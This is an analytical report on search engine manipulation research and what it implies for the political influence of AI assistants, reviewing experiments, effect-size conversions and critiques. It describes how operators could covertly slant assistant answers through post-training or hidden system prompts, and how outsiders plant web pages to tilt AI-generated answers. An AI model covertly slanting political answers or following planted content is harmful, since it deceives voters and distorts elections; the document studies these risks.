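# What Search Engine Manipulation Research Predicts About the Political Influence of AI Assistants

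## Search rankings, feeds and AI assistants as sources of political influence

Search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants all affect which political information people see. A search engine ranks web pages, and a feed picks posts. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system built on a large language model, and it answers questions in its own words. All three leave out most of the available material, and what they leave out or put first can favour one side of a dispute.

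Much of the evidence on how this selection affects voters comes from search engines. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more without the voters noticing. An assistant might have a larger effect because it chooses the words as well as the sources. But field experiments on social media feeds have found small effects or none, and a conversation differs from a page of links in ways that could strengthen or weaken the influence.

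Search engines and AI assistants are also merging. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 test queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that Google answered with AI-written text rose from 42% to 67%. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that tens of millions of people now ask chatbots for information they once looked up through search, and that the industry expects chatbots to become more like search engines.

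### How each system chooses what people see

A search engine scores the pages in its index against each query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the main signals: the meaning of the query, matching words on the page, links from other prominent sites, ease of use, and the searcher's location, settings and history. The weights vary, and freshness counts for more in news searches. Google also improves its results with data on which links people click, how long they hover and how quickly they come back, according to passages of the court's opinion reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google says that political leanings play no part in its rankings. A ranking could still favor one side without any political signal, for instance if that side's pages attract more links.

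A feed usually selects posts without a query. It gathers candidates from accounts the user follows and from strangers, then predicts how likely the user is to click, watch, like or reply to each one. The highest-scoring posts appear first. Political posts appear among the others, often when the user was not looking for them.

An assistant composes its answers, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the stages of development that shape them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in enormous collections of text. Given a question about the capital of France, a model at this stage may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning, which uses example questions paired with good answers, teaches it to reply "Paris". Human raters then rank several answers to the same question, and the developer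 adjusts the model towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. These later stages are called post-training. The developer then gives the finished model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it reads before the user's message, and sometimes adds filters that block or alter answers.

Many assistants also search the web first and write from the pages they find. Either way, the user gets a single text, which Aral and colleagues describe as an answer "delivered in one voice". The user has little idea what the assistant left out, whereas someone looking at ten links can at least see that there are ten.

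### Where slant can enter an assistant

Slant is a systematic tendency of answers, rankings or feeds to favour one side of a contested issue. It can enter an AI assistant at any stage of development, and again when the assistant looks up information.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the text used to train three families of open models. Every collection had between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the documents and the stance of the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1, and most models showed this pattern before any post-training. A correlation over eight issues cannot establish that the documents caused the answers.

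*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing cause. The researchers further trained a small open model on Chinese news scripted by the government. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The Chinese part of one open training collection already contained about 41 times as many documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The paper's audits date from 2023 and 2024, and Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models reproduce state-media phrases at substantially higher rates.

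*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) traces models' political preferences to post-training, when models are trained on preferred answers. Bladon and Bent compared seven models before and after post-training by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one country shooting down the other's aircraft. Six of the seven showed little preference beforehand. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their developers' side, but with so few models, a split of at least six to one would occur by chance one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also accept that models may have preferences before post-training that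 a forced choice does not reveal.

That finding does not necessarily contradict Ceron and colleagues, because the two teams asked about different subjects in different ways, and both stages probably contribute. In the data Ceron and colleagues examined, the post-training sets contained less political text than the pre-training sets, but that text was more lopsided. Post-training matters more for deliberate manipulation because it is much easier to change. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used roughly a thousand training prompts to raise a model's score for even-handed framing from 21% to 62%. They aimed to remove slant, but a developer who rewarded slant could probably add it about as easily.

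Hidden instructions, called a system prompt, can steer an assistant without any training. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Singh and Kirsten, 2025) describes how the company that provides a model writes one layer of instructions and the businesses that build on the model add their own, without seeing each other's additions. Users see none of these instructions. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such framing explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. Most persuasion experiments use system prompts because they let researchers compare a steered assistant, which is instructed to favour a side, with an unsteered one, which answers as its developer released it.

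*VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) classified the pages that four AI systems cited when people asked for voting advice before Japan's 2026 general election. The press supplied 46% to 61% of citations, and sites published by parties, candidates or other interested bodies supplied 25% to 44%. Independent institutions such as government agencies supplied at most 3%. So a good part of the material these systems cited about the parties came from pages that the parties could write themselves.

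Studies have not found a consistent political lean in the sources that AI systems cite. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that an Icelandic public information service cited news outlets whose audiences lean somewhat to the right of the population. In 287 answers, the service never cited the public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cites fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary search does, while *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that the sources of every engine it tested leaned left. These results can both be true, because Aral and colleagues measured a difference from ordinary search, while the 2025 study used different queries and scored sources on a fixed scale. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026)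 found that most models favor left-leaning and centrist outlets regardless of an article's content, and that instructing them to avoid bias does little to change this.

People with no access to an AI assistant can still influence its answers by planting content for it to read. Zhang and Xiao found that rewriting a single page with a particular party in mind often made the resulting answer mention that party more.

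Developers disclose only part of this process, and Timoneda points out that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. This makes it very hard to assign blame, but it matters much less for forecasting influence, because voters read the same words whichever step produced them.

### Deliberate slant, accidental slant and open advocacy

Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish what a system's makers intend from what the system does once people use it. One of their examples is a filter that was meant to remove harmful text from a large training collection but also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. Waight and colleagues likewise believe the influence of state media on models has so far been unintentional, though they worry that governments will now see the opportunity.

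Accidental slant may last for years and reach every user, but nobody has tuned it to win an election. An operator who slants answers on purpose can choose which election to influence, when to act and which users to target, and can keep each answer mild enough to go unnoticed. The experiments with deliberately slanted material are therefore better evidence of what an operator could do than of what assistants are doing to voters today.

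In open advocacy, an assistant says, for example, that it supports the Greens and gives its reasons, so the user knows to discount what follows. Covert slant is not disclosed to users and is hard to see in any single answer. Phan and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a speech that was well received and also contained controversial claims, where the impression depends on which half comes last. They also asked GPT-5.5 for the same attack on Christianity and on Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique. Each reply is defensible on its own, and the asymmetry shows only when someone compares them.

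Calling an answer slanted also implies a standard of balance, and people disagree about the standard. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, ran neutral queries before the 2024 European Parliament elections and found that search results named radical-right parties and politicians more often than polls, past results or press coverage would predict. No standard is obviously right, so they had to try several: equal attention for every party, attention in proportion to seats, or attention in proportion to news coverage. Researchers need less agreement about balance to study influence, because they can give two groups of people different versions of the same information and measure how far apart their opinions end up.

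### How experiments measure influence

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 400 undecided voters in a mayoral race between Reed and Cole and randomly assign each person to one of two assistants. One group of 200 talks to an assistant with hidden instructions to favour Reed. The other 200, the control group, talk to a balanced version. Everyone names a preferred candidate before and after the conversation, and rates Reed from 0 to 100 at the end.

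| | Steered assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer Reed before | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Prefer Reed after | 120 of 200 (60%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| Average rating of Reed after | 56 | 52 |

Using a coin toss to decide who goes in which group is a form of random assignment. It makes the two groups alike on average in age, party loyalty and even traits nobody asked about, so any difference between them at the end is caused by either the assistant or chance.

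Within the steered group, support for Reed rose by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. The number of Reed supporters rose by 20%, from 100 people to 120. The search experiments usually report this second kind of figure, called vote manipulation power (VMP), which is the percentage increase in the number of participants who choose the favoured candidate after exposure. A VMP of 20% does not mean that a fifth of the voters changed their minds. VMP also depends heavily on the candidate's initial support. If only 40 people had preferred Reed at the start and 20 more had joined them, the rise would still be 10 points, but the VMP would be 50%.

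A before-and-after measurement can include changes that the assistant's slant didn't cause. Some people would have warmed to Reed after reading anything about the race, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The control group, which went through the same procedure, gained 2 points. Subtracting that from the gain in the slanted group leaves 8 points as the best estimate of the slant's effect.

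A 95% confidence interval is a range of effects compatible with the data, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. Here the interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the slant may have had no effect. With 4,000 participants and the same percentages, it would narrow to between 5 and 11 points.

The ratings need another measure, because one study may use a scale of 0 to 100 and another a scale of 1 to 7. Cohen's d, a standardised effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the example is 20, then

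d = (56 − 52) / 20 = 0.2.

When ratings follow a bell curve, an effect size (d) of 0.2 moves a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Those labels are a poor guide in politics, because a "small" shift across a whole electorate would change the outcome of many elections.

### From search experiments to a forecast

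With these tools, a forecast about assistants can start from the search experiments. The forecaster first needs to establish what participants saw and what the headline percentages count, then convert those percentages into percentage points and standardised effects that can be compared with results from feeds and assistants. The converted figures should then be reduced, because outside the laboratory people forget, hear from other sources and often know the candidates already, and adjusted for the ways in which a conversation differs from a list. The forecaster can test the resulting estimate against experiments in which people talked to steered assistants. If the estimate holds up, it can be scaled to an electorate by asking how many voters are both persuadable and likely to consult an assistant about politics. The size of the remaining effect also determines how slight a slant auditors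 must be able to detect, and so how many answers or users they need.

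## Reading the search-ranking experiments

The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is the change in opinions or voting preferences caused by search rankings that favour one side. Most of the evidence that SEME can move votes comes from one experimental design. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, of the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, introduced the design in a 2015 paper. Epstein described it to a US Senate subcommittee in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), which reprints the 2015 paper in full.

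### What participants see and do

Participants first read a short biography of each candidate and rate each one on overall impression, trust and liking. They then mark their preference on a scale from −5 to +5, with one candidate at each end, and say who they would vote for if the election were held that day. The voting question has no "undecided" option.

Participants then spend up to 15 minutes doing research with Kadoodle, a mock search engine built to resemble Google. It lists 30 results, six to a page. The results and the web pages behind them are real, but the researchers disable the links on those pages so that participants can't navigate elsewhere. Participants can open any results in any order and stop when they like. Then they answer the same questions again.

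All participants can reach the same 30 web pages, so the slant comes entirely from the order. Independent raters score how strongly each page favours one candidate or the other. Participants are then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first sees the pages ranked from most favourable to candidate A to most favourable to candidate B, and the second sees the reverse. The third is a control group, which sees an order that favours neither candidate, usually by alternating between them.

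In the first experiments, participants spent most of their time on the first page of results and clicked less often on lower-ranked results, much as people do on real search engines. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a later study from Epstein's group, people who saw an ordinary list opened about four results on average. Someone whose list ranks one side's pages first therefore reads mostly that side, even though the other side's pages are only a few clicks away.

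### Five experiments in two countries

Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. In the first three, held in San Diego with 102 people each, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010. The researchers picked a foreign election so that participants would have no settled preference. Participants' average familiarity rating was 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

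In the first experiment, with a fully sorted list, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 48.4%, and a quarter of the people in the slanted groups showed signs of noticing the slant. The next two experiments added masking, which means mixing in a few items that favour the other side to hide the slant. Swapping the results in positions 4 and 27 left five of the six first-page results favouring the same candidate. VMP was 63.3%, and the share who noticed fell to 15%. Swapping positions 3 and 28 instead gave a VMP of 36.7%, and nobody appeared to notice.

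With only 34 people in each group, these three figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the last one runs from 19% to 54%, so the experiments cannot show whether masking weakens the effect. They do suggest that one contrary item near the top makes a slant much harder to notice.

The fourth experiment used the stronger mask and the same Australian candidates. Its 2,100 participants came from all 50 US states and were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. VMP was 37.1%. Weighting the sample to resemble the US population lowered it to between 33.5% and 36.7%, depending on the method. About 9% of the participants who saw slanted lists showed awareness of the slant.

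For the fifth experiment, the researchers recruited 2,150 people in India who had not yet voted in the 2014 election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, while that election was under way. The lists favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. Participants knew the candidates well, with average familiarity between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. VMP fell to 10.6%. Only ten people showed any sign of noticing the slant.

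### Converting vote manipulation power into percentage points

The formula is

VMP = (after − before) / before

where "before" and "after" are the numbers of people, in all the slanted groups together, who chose the candidate their own list favoured. In the fourth experiment 701 of 1,400 people did so before searching and 961 did so afterwards, so VMP is 260 / 701, or 37.1%. As a share of everyone in those groups, support for the favoured candidate rose from 50.1% to 68.6%. That is a move of 18.6 percentage points.

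The favoured candidate's gain in percentage points is the VMP multiplied by that candidate's starting share. In an evenly split group, a VMP of 39% raises the share from 50% to 69.5%, a gain of 19.5 points. The other candidate loses the same 19.5 points, so the margin becomes 39 points. VMP therefore equals the change in the margin in an even two-way race, which is why Epstein and Robertson can use it directly in their formula for the largest winning margin that slanted rankings could overturn.

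VMP is calculated without the control group, but with two candidates and groups of equal size, any drift in opinion unrelated to the rankings cancels out. In the fourth experiment, the control group drifted 6 points towards Gillard. This drift adds to the gain in the group whose list favoured Gillard and subtracts the same amount from the gain in Abbott's group. Compared with the control group after the search, Gillard did 16.0 points better among people whose list favoured her, and Abbott did 21.3 points better among people whose list favoured him. The average is again 18.6.

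The way VMP is described is a bigger problem than the way it is calculated. Epstein and Robertson call it "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed", but Zweig objected in *Watching the watchers* that it adds together the effects of favouring different candidates, whereas a real manipulator would favour only one. In her hypothetical example, three candidates each start with 200 votes in every one of three groups of 600 people, and each group sees a list that lifts a different candidate to 420. VMP is then 110%, although each favoured candidate gained only 37 percentage points. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, states that slanted results can shift the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters, but in the fourth experiment the net movement was under 19% of participants.

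In India, among people whose list favoured the candidate in question, support for Gandhi rose from 16.2% to 20.3%, and support for Modi rose from 57.1% to 61.4%. Both gained about 4 points, but Gandhi's lower starting share gives him a VMP of 25%, against 7% for Modi. Kejriwal gained 2.3 points. Across the three groups, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150, a gain of 3.6 points. Zweig likewise puts the effect at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

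The India experiment had no neutral group for comparison. Each candidate did about 5 to 7 points better in the group whose search results favoured that candidate than in the groups whose results favoured a rival, but part of that gap comes from the results slanted against the candidate.

Epstein and Robertson also report a VMP of 19.8% for India, calculated after removing 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argued that a search company could identify such voters and not show them the slanted list. Working back from their figures gives 133 people who moved towards the favoured candidate. Because they removed the 56 after seeing their answers, the 19.8% counts only the gains. The experiment did not test whether anyone could have identified those people beforehand.

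The 80% figure is the VMP in the fourth experiment for moderate Republicans, one of many overlapping groups the researchers examined. Zweig compares looking through groups this way to throwing a die until you get a run of sixes. Small groups produce extreme values in both directions (conservative women in India had a VMP of −11.8%), so neither figure is a sensible input for a forecast.

### Replications, warnings and other topics

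In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the design with David Cameron and Ed Miliband in the last days before Britain's 2015 general election. The 3,600 participants came from 39 countries, but 86% were American. Among participants who saw no warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier national experiment.

The study also tested two warnings. A banner above the results told one set of participants that the page was biased and named the candidate it favoured. VMP fell to 22.1%, equivalent to a gain of about 11 points for that candidate if the groups began evenly split. Another set saw the banner and a label beside every result showing which candidate it favoured. VMP fell further, to 13.8%, or a gain of about 7 points. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower results, especially from the 16th onwards,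 where the pages for the other candidate began.

Only alternating the results removed the shift completely. This is not very surprising, because the alternating list was also the control condition and favoured no candidate. Still, it shows that balance protected people without requiring them to notice anything. The warnings required somebody to know already which way the list leaned, and an operator who slants answers covertly would be unlikely to disclose that.

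The banner results also show a weakness in how these studies measure awareness. To avoid planting the idea of bias, the researchers ask only whether anything about the results "bothered" the participant, then look for words such as "biased" or "slanted" in the reply. By this test, 8.1% of participants noticed the slant without a warning, and only 21.5% did when a banner on the screen announced it. Either most of the people shown the banner overlooked it, or the question misses many people who know the list is slanted. The researchers call their figure a lower bound, and the near-zero awareness in India should be read with the same caution.

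Among people who were not warned, those who noticed the slant moved further towards the favoured candidate (a VMP of 67.9%) than those who did not (36.8%). Epstein and Robertson saw a similar pattern in 2015 and suggested that people trust rankings so much that they take a visible slant as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. Alternatively, people who read more attentively may both notice more and absorb more. Among people who saw the warning banner, the pattern reversed, and those who showed awareness of the slant moved less than those who did not.

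Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the design to questions other than elections. In March 2016, they asked 1,137 Americans whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic could take part. The number choosing the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively, all statistically significant increases. The lists had no mask to hide the slant, and between 29% and 50% of participants noticed it. The shift was smallest on sexual orientation, where people already knew the arguments best.

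The table puts these results on two common scales. The effect size d comes from a standard approximation for two-way choices:

d ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds after / odds before)

where the odds are the number who chose the favoured side divided by the number who did not.

| Experiment | Chose the favoured side, before and after | VMP | Points | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 31 → 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 0.50 |
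| San Diego, light mask | 30 → 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 0.65 |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 30 → 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 0.36 |
| US national sample | 701 → 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 0.43 |
| India, 2014 election | 728 → 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| UK candidates, no warning | 400 → 556 of 800, assuming an even start | 39.0% | 19.5 | 0.45 |
| Artificial intelligence | 124 → 155 of 246 | 25.0% | 12.6 | 0.28 |
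| Fracking | 136 → 178 of 286 | 30.9% | 14.7 | 0.33 |
| Sexual orientation | 135 → 159 of 252 | 17.8% | 9.5 | 0.22 |

The ratings from Epstein and Li provide a rough check on the last column. After searching, the two groups shown rankings with opposite slants differed by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations on the 11-point preference scale. Their average distance from the control group was therefore 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the approximation gives.

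A slanted list can help the favoured candidate or hurt the opponent. In *The Answer Bot Effect*, the 208 people who saw an ordinary slanted list had a VMP of 44.1%, and nearly all of the change in their impressions was a lower opinion of the opponent. Their average impression of the opponent fell by 2.65 on a ten-point scale, while their impression of the favoured candidate fell by 0.2. The US national experiment of 2015 produced a more even mix of help to the favoured candidate and harm to the opponent.

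### Order effects and exposure effects

A slanted list could persuade people in two ways. An order effect is the influence of what is placed first. An exposure effect is the influence of reading mostly material that supports one side, whatever its order. The standard design mixes the two, because a list that puts one side first also leads people to read mostly that side.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate them in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed 364 people a single page of ten results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. All participants held mild views on their topic and had to spend at least two minutes on the page. Some saw the two sides well mixed, some saw a moderately slanted order, and some saw all five results for one side above all five for the other. The researchers preregistered the study,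 publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

After reading, 70% of participants had moved by at least one point on a seven-point scale. But the average size of the change did not differ significantly among the three levels of ranking bias. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if ranking had no effect as if it had one. The researchers concluded that order effects probably do not drive SEME.

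This contradicts the earlier experiments less than it seems to, because the main test measured how much each person's opinion changed but not in which direction. Suppose two people who see a slanted list both move one point towards the favoured side, while two people who see a mixed list move one point in opposite directions. The average size of change is one point in both cases, but only the slanted list has moved opinion overall. Draws and colleagues ignored direction because half of their lists favoured each side and the movements might have cancelled out. They could have avoided that problem and kept the direction by counting every movement towards the favoured side as positive.

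Their exploratory analysis did look at direction, and there the slant seems to matter:

| Ranking bias | Average change, supporting side first | Average change, opposing side first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | +0.13 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | +0.21 | +0.04 | 0.17 |
| Extreme | +0.50 | −0.17 | 0.67 |

If ranking made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap between opposite slants is nearly half a standard deviation, which puts each slant about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. That is close to the smallest effect in Epstein and Li's experiments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a new test.

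People read different pages depending on the ranking. Under the extreme slant, supporting pages made up 74% of the pages people opened when ranked first and 32% when ranked last. Across the whole study, people who opened a larger share of supporting pages tended to move further towards support, with a correlation of 0.34. Another 77 participants read equal numbers of pages from both sides, and the order of the list made no detectable difference for them. With so few people, only a fairly large effect would have been detectable. Still, these results suggest that ranking influences opinion mainly by changing what people read.

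But Draws and colleagues did not assign people to read particular pages, so some participants may have opened supporting pages because they were already starting to favor that side. A later study from Delft University of Technology gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) asked 255 people to look for arguments about abortion or obesity to prepare for a mock debate. In the slanted lists, the first six results all agreed or all disagreed with the participant's view.

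The ranking strongly affected what people read. Pages that agreed with the participant made up 72% of clicks when they were listed first and 28% when the disagreeing pages were. But opinions did not shift to match, as only 4% of people who saw disagreeing pages first switched sides, compared with 12% of those who saw agreeing pages first. If reading one side were enough to persuade people, a difference this large should have changed opinions. The study did find that people who clicked on more agreeing pages tended to strengthen their views, but much of that correlation probably comes from people choosing what they wanted to read.

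Almost all of these participants had made up their minds beforehand. Of the 13 undecided people who saw a slanted list, four adopted the view that dominated the top of the list, four adopted the opposite view and five stayed undecided, which is too small a sample to draw conclusions about undecided voters. In *How Is Attitude Change in Web Search Influenced by Users' Informedness?*, Kulane (2023) used the same two topics and found that 58% of people with weak attitudes changed them, compared with 23% of people with strong ones. Kulane also co-wrote the 2024 paper and the two samples may overlap, so they should not count as separate confirmation. Exposure can probably change the views of people whose opinions are weak, but has little effect on the rest.

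The search experiments are much more relevant to AI assistants if people are persuaded mainly by the content they read rather than by its position in a list, because an assistant writes one continuous answer. A slanted search engine can only rank the other side's pages lower, and in the extreme condition of the Draws study, between a quarter and a third of the pages people opened still came from the lower-ranked side. An assistant decides how much of each side appears in the answer at all, and the answer has no lower-ranked results to open. If exposure matters more than position, putting the opposing view first would also do little to balance an answer whose remaining paragraphs all argue for one side.

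### Limits of the evidence, and the replies

The largest effects were among people who knew almost nothing about the candidates. Americans reading about Abbott and Gillard had only two short biographies and Kadoodle's search results to go on. Zweig finds it unsurprising that any information sways people in a contest they don't care about. The fourth experiment supports the point, with a VMP of 38.7% among people with low familiarity and 19.3% among the rest.

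Epstein and Robertson ran the Indian experiment to answer this objection, and they found an effect among real voters in a real campaign. In percentage points, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the US national sample. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Indian race had three candidates rather than two and many participants probably had a preference already. The researchers also admit that they chose the pages with a limited understanding of Indian politics. After a local consultant helped them adjust the rankings, VMP rose from 9.5% to 12.3%, although the confidence intervals overlap. They argue that a company able to optimise and target its rankings could reach at least 20%, but this is conjecture, and the highest VMP they measured without excluding any participants was 12.3%.

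The forced choice may exaggerate the effect. A person who goes from barely preferring Abbott to barely preferring Gillard counts as a full vote changed, though they might stay at home on election day. But the forced choice did not create the effect, because the groups shown slanted rankings in the fourth experiment also moved apart by about 3 points on the scale from −5 to +5.

All the experiments measured opinions within minutes of the search. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect could be transient, but argue that real users would see slanted rankings repeatedly over weeks. Their group has since reported in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that repeated exposure produces larger shifts.

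The search task was artificial too. In the 2017 study, participants could not change the query, which was "UK Politics 'David Cameron' OR 'Ed Miliband'". Zweig wonders what real question would produce a single list of pages about rival candidates. A voter who types one candidate's name gets a different selection, and one who searches for a tax policy may get pages that mention no candidate. Participants had also agreed to research the candidates, and no campaign advertising or friends interrupted them. Epstein and Li reply that in other respects their simulator probably understates the effect, because it lacked the search suggestions and answer boxes that Google adds.

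Many participants came from Mechanical Turk, which later developed a problem with bots. Epstein and Li say they collected their data before most concerns about bots arose, and they acknowledge that their sample may not represent the public.

Epstein, one of the researchers, also campaigns on the subject. In his Senate testimony, he claimed that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024, and he asked for funding to complete a nationwide system for monitoring technology companies. The ranking experiments cannot establish that Google did this, because the researchers slanted the rankings themselves.

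Campaigning does not invalidate a randomised experiment. The group published its data for the 2015 and 2017 studies, and David Lazer and Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, worked at Northeastern University rather than at Epstein's institute. The presentation is more of a concern, because reporting VMP instead of percentage points, removing participants who moved away from the favoured candidate and quoting the most responsive subgroup all make the effect look larger.

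SEME has less independent support than Epstein's group suggests. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as partial or full replications. Epstein is an author of eight, including one about people's willingness to disclose personal information. One of the other seven is the study by Draws and colleagues, whose main result was null. However, Draws and colleagues cite experiments by other teams in which slanted search results changed attitudes to vaccination and medical treatments, so the basic effect is probably real. But estimates of its size in an election depend much more on one group's work. An independent, preregistered repeat of the Indian experiment would be more useful than another study in which Americans choose between candidates for Australian prime minister.

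A forecast should therefore start from different numbers for different contests. For an obscure local race, or a ballot measure few voters have heard of, the US experiments give a reasonable starting estimate of roughly 10 to 20 points among undecided people who read the slanted material. For a national election between familiar candidates, the Indian figure of about 4 points is the better choice, even though it comes from a single experiment.

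## From a list of links to a single answer

The ranking experiments gave people a list of 30 pages, so they could reach the other side's case in a few clicks. Search pages now often show a direct answer, and many people stop there. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to a website in the first four months of 2026.

Agarwal and Sen showed in a field experiment that AI-written answers are one reason people click on fewer search results. In early 2026, they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension. For a random group of them, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results pages. When an overview appeared, users clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary results, and the number of searches without any click rose by 34.5%. The drop came from searches where the overview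 was at the top of the page. Links inside the overviews got only about 8% of all clicks. The experiment did not measure opinions, but it suggests that a slanted summary would face less competition from other pages than a slanted ranking does.

Epstein's group ran the first experiments on how such answers affect votes. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports three of them, which asked 1,736 American participants the same before-and-after questions as the ranking studies.

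### Three experiments with slanted answers

In the first experiment, 421 people chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Everyone got a list of results slanted towards one candidate, and about half also saw an answer box above the list, in which either Gillard or Abbott was described as "the better candidate". Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a preference scale from −5 to +5, people moved 1.89 points with the box and 1.96 without it. People who saw the box opened fewer pages, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25, so the box replaced some of their reading without adding any detectable persuasion.

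The second experiment placed an answer box that favoured one candidate above search results that alternated between the candidates. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 38.6% among the 119 people who saw the box. Because the search results were balanced, the box probably produced the whole shift.

Yet the same people hardly changed how they rated the candidates relative to each other. On a ten-point scale, their impression of the favoured candidate fell by 1.14 and their impression of the opponent fell by 1.76. The researchers classed this gap, and similar gaps for trust and liking, as not significant. Two of the three would be significant at the usual 5% level, so there may be a small real change. The researchers point out that the box contained almost no information about the candidates. Many participants seem to have switched to a candidate without thinking much better of them.

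The third experiment used "Dyslexa", an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Its 1,138 participants chose between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2019. They picked questions from a list of ten and heard Dyslexa's answers. VMP was 43.8% after one slanted answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. In two further groups, the second answer favoured the opponent to mask the bias, and VMP was 59.2% after four answers and 50.0% after six.

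The two slanted versions of these answers used nearly the same sentences with the candidates' names swapped. Whichever candidate the answers favoured wanted closer relations with the United States, while the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. At least one version must therefore have been misleading, rather than just a selection of true facts. The researchers also chose topics they expected to interest Americans and avoided divisive ones such as abortion. An operator who kept to defensible statements about a real campaign would have less persuasive material.

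### Comparing votes with movement on a scale

Participants in all three experiments both marked the preference scale and chose a candidate, so the two measures can be compared for the same people. The scale has ten steps from end to end, so one step equals 10 points on a scale of 100. The second column of figures is based on the assumption that each group began evenly split, which makes the gain in percentage points half the VMP.

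| Slanted material | VMP | Gain in votes, percentage points | Movement on the scale, points out of 100 | d on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 44.1% | 22.1 | 19.6 | 0.56 |
| Ranking and answer box | 48.7% | 24.4 | 18.9 | 0.55 |
| Answer box above balanced results | 38.6% | 19.3 | 8.9 | 0.26 |
| One spoken answer | 43.8% | 21.9 | 10.9 | 0.42 |
| Four spoken answers | 59.5% | 29.8 | 24.2 | 0.93 |
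| Four, one of them masked | 59.2% | 29.6 | 14.8 | 0.52 |
| Six spoken answers | 65.8% | 32.9 | 24.6 | 1.04 |
| Six, one of them masked | 50.0% | 25.0 | 20.6 | 0.79 |

In the second experiment, the average preference for the favoured candidate rose from 0.08 to 0.97, a shift of 0.89 steps, or about 9 points out of 100. The answer box's VMP was almost as high as that of a slanted ranking, but the box moved people less than half as far on the scale.

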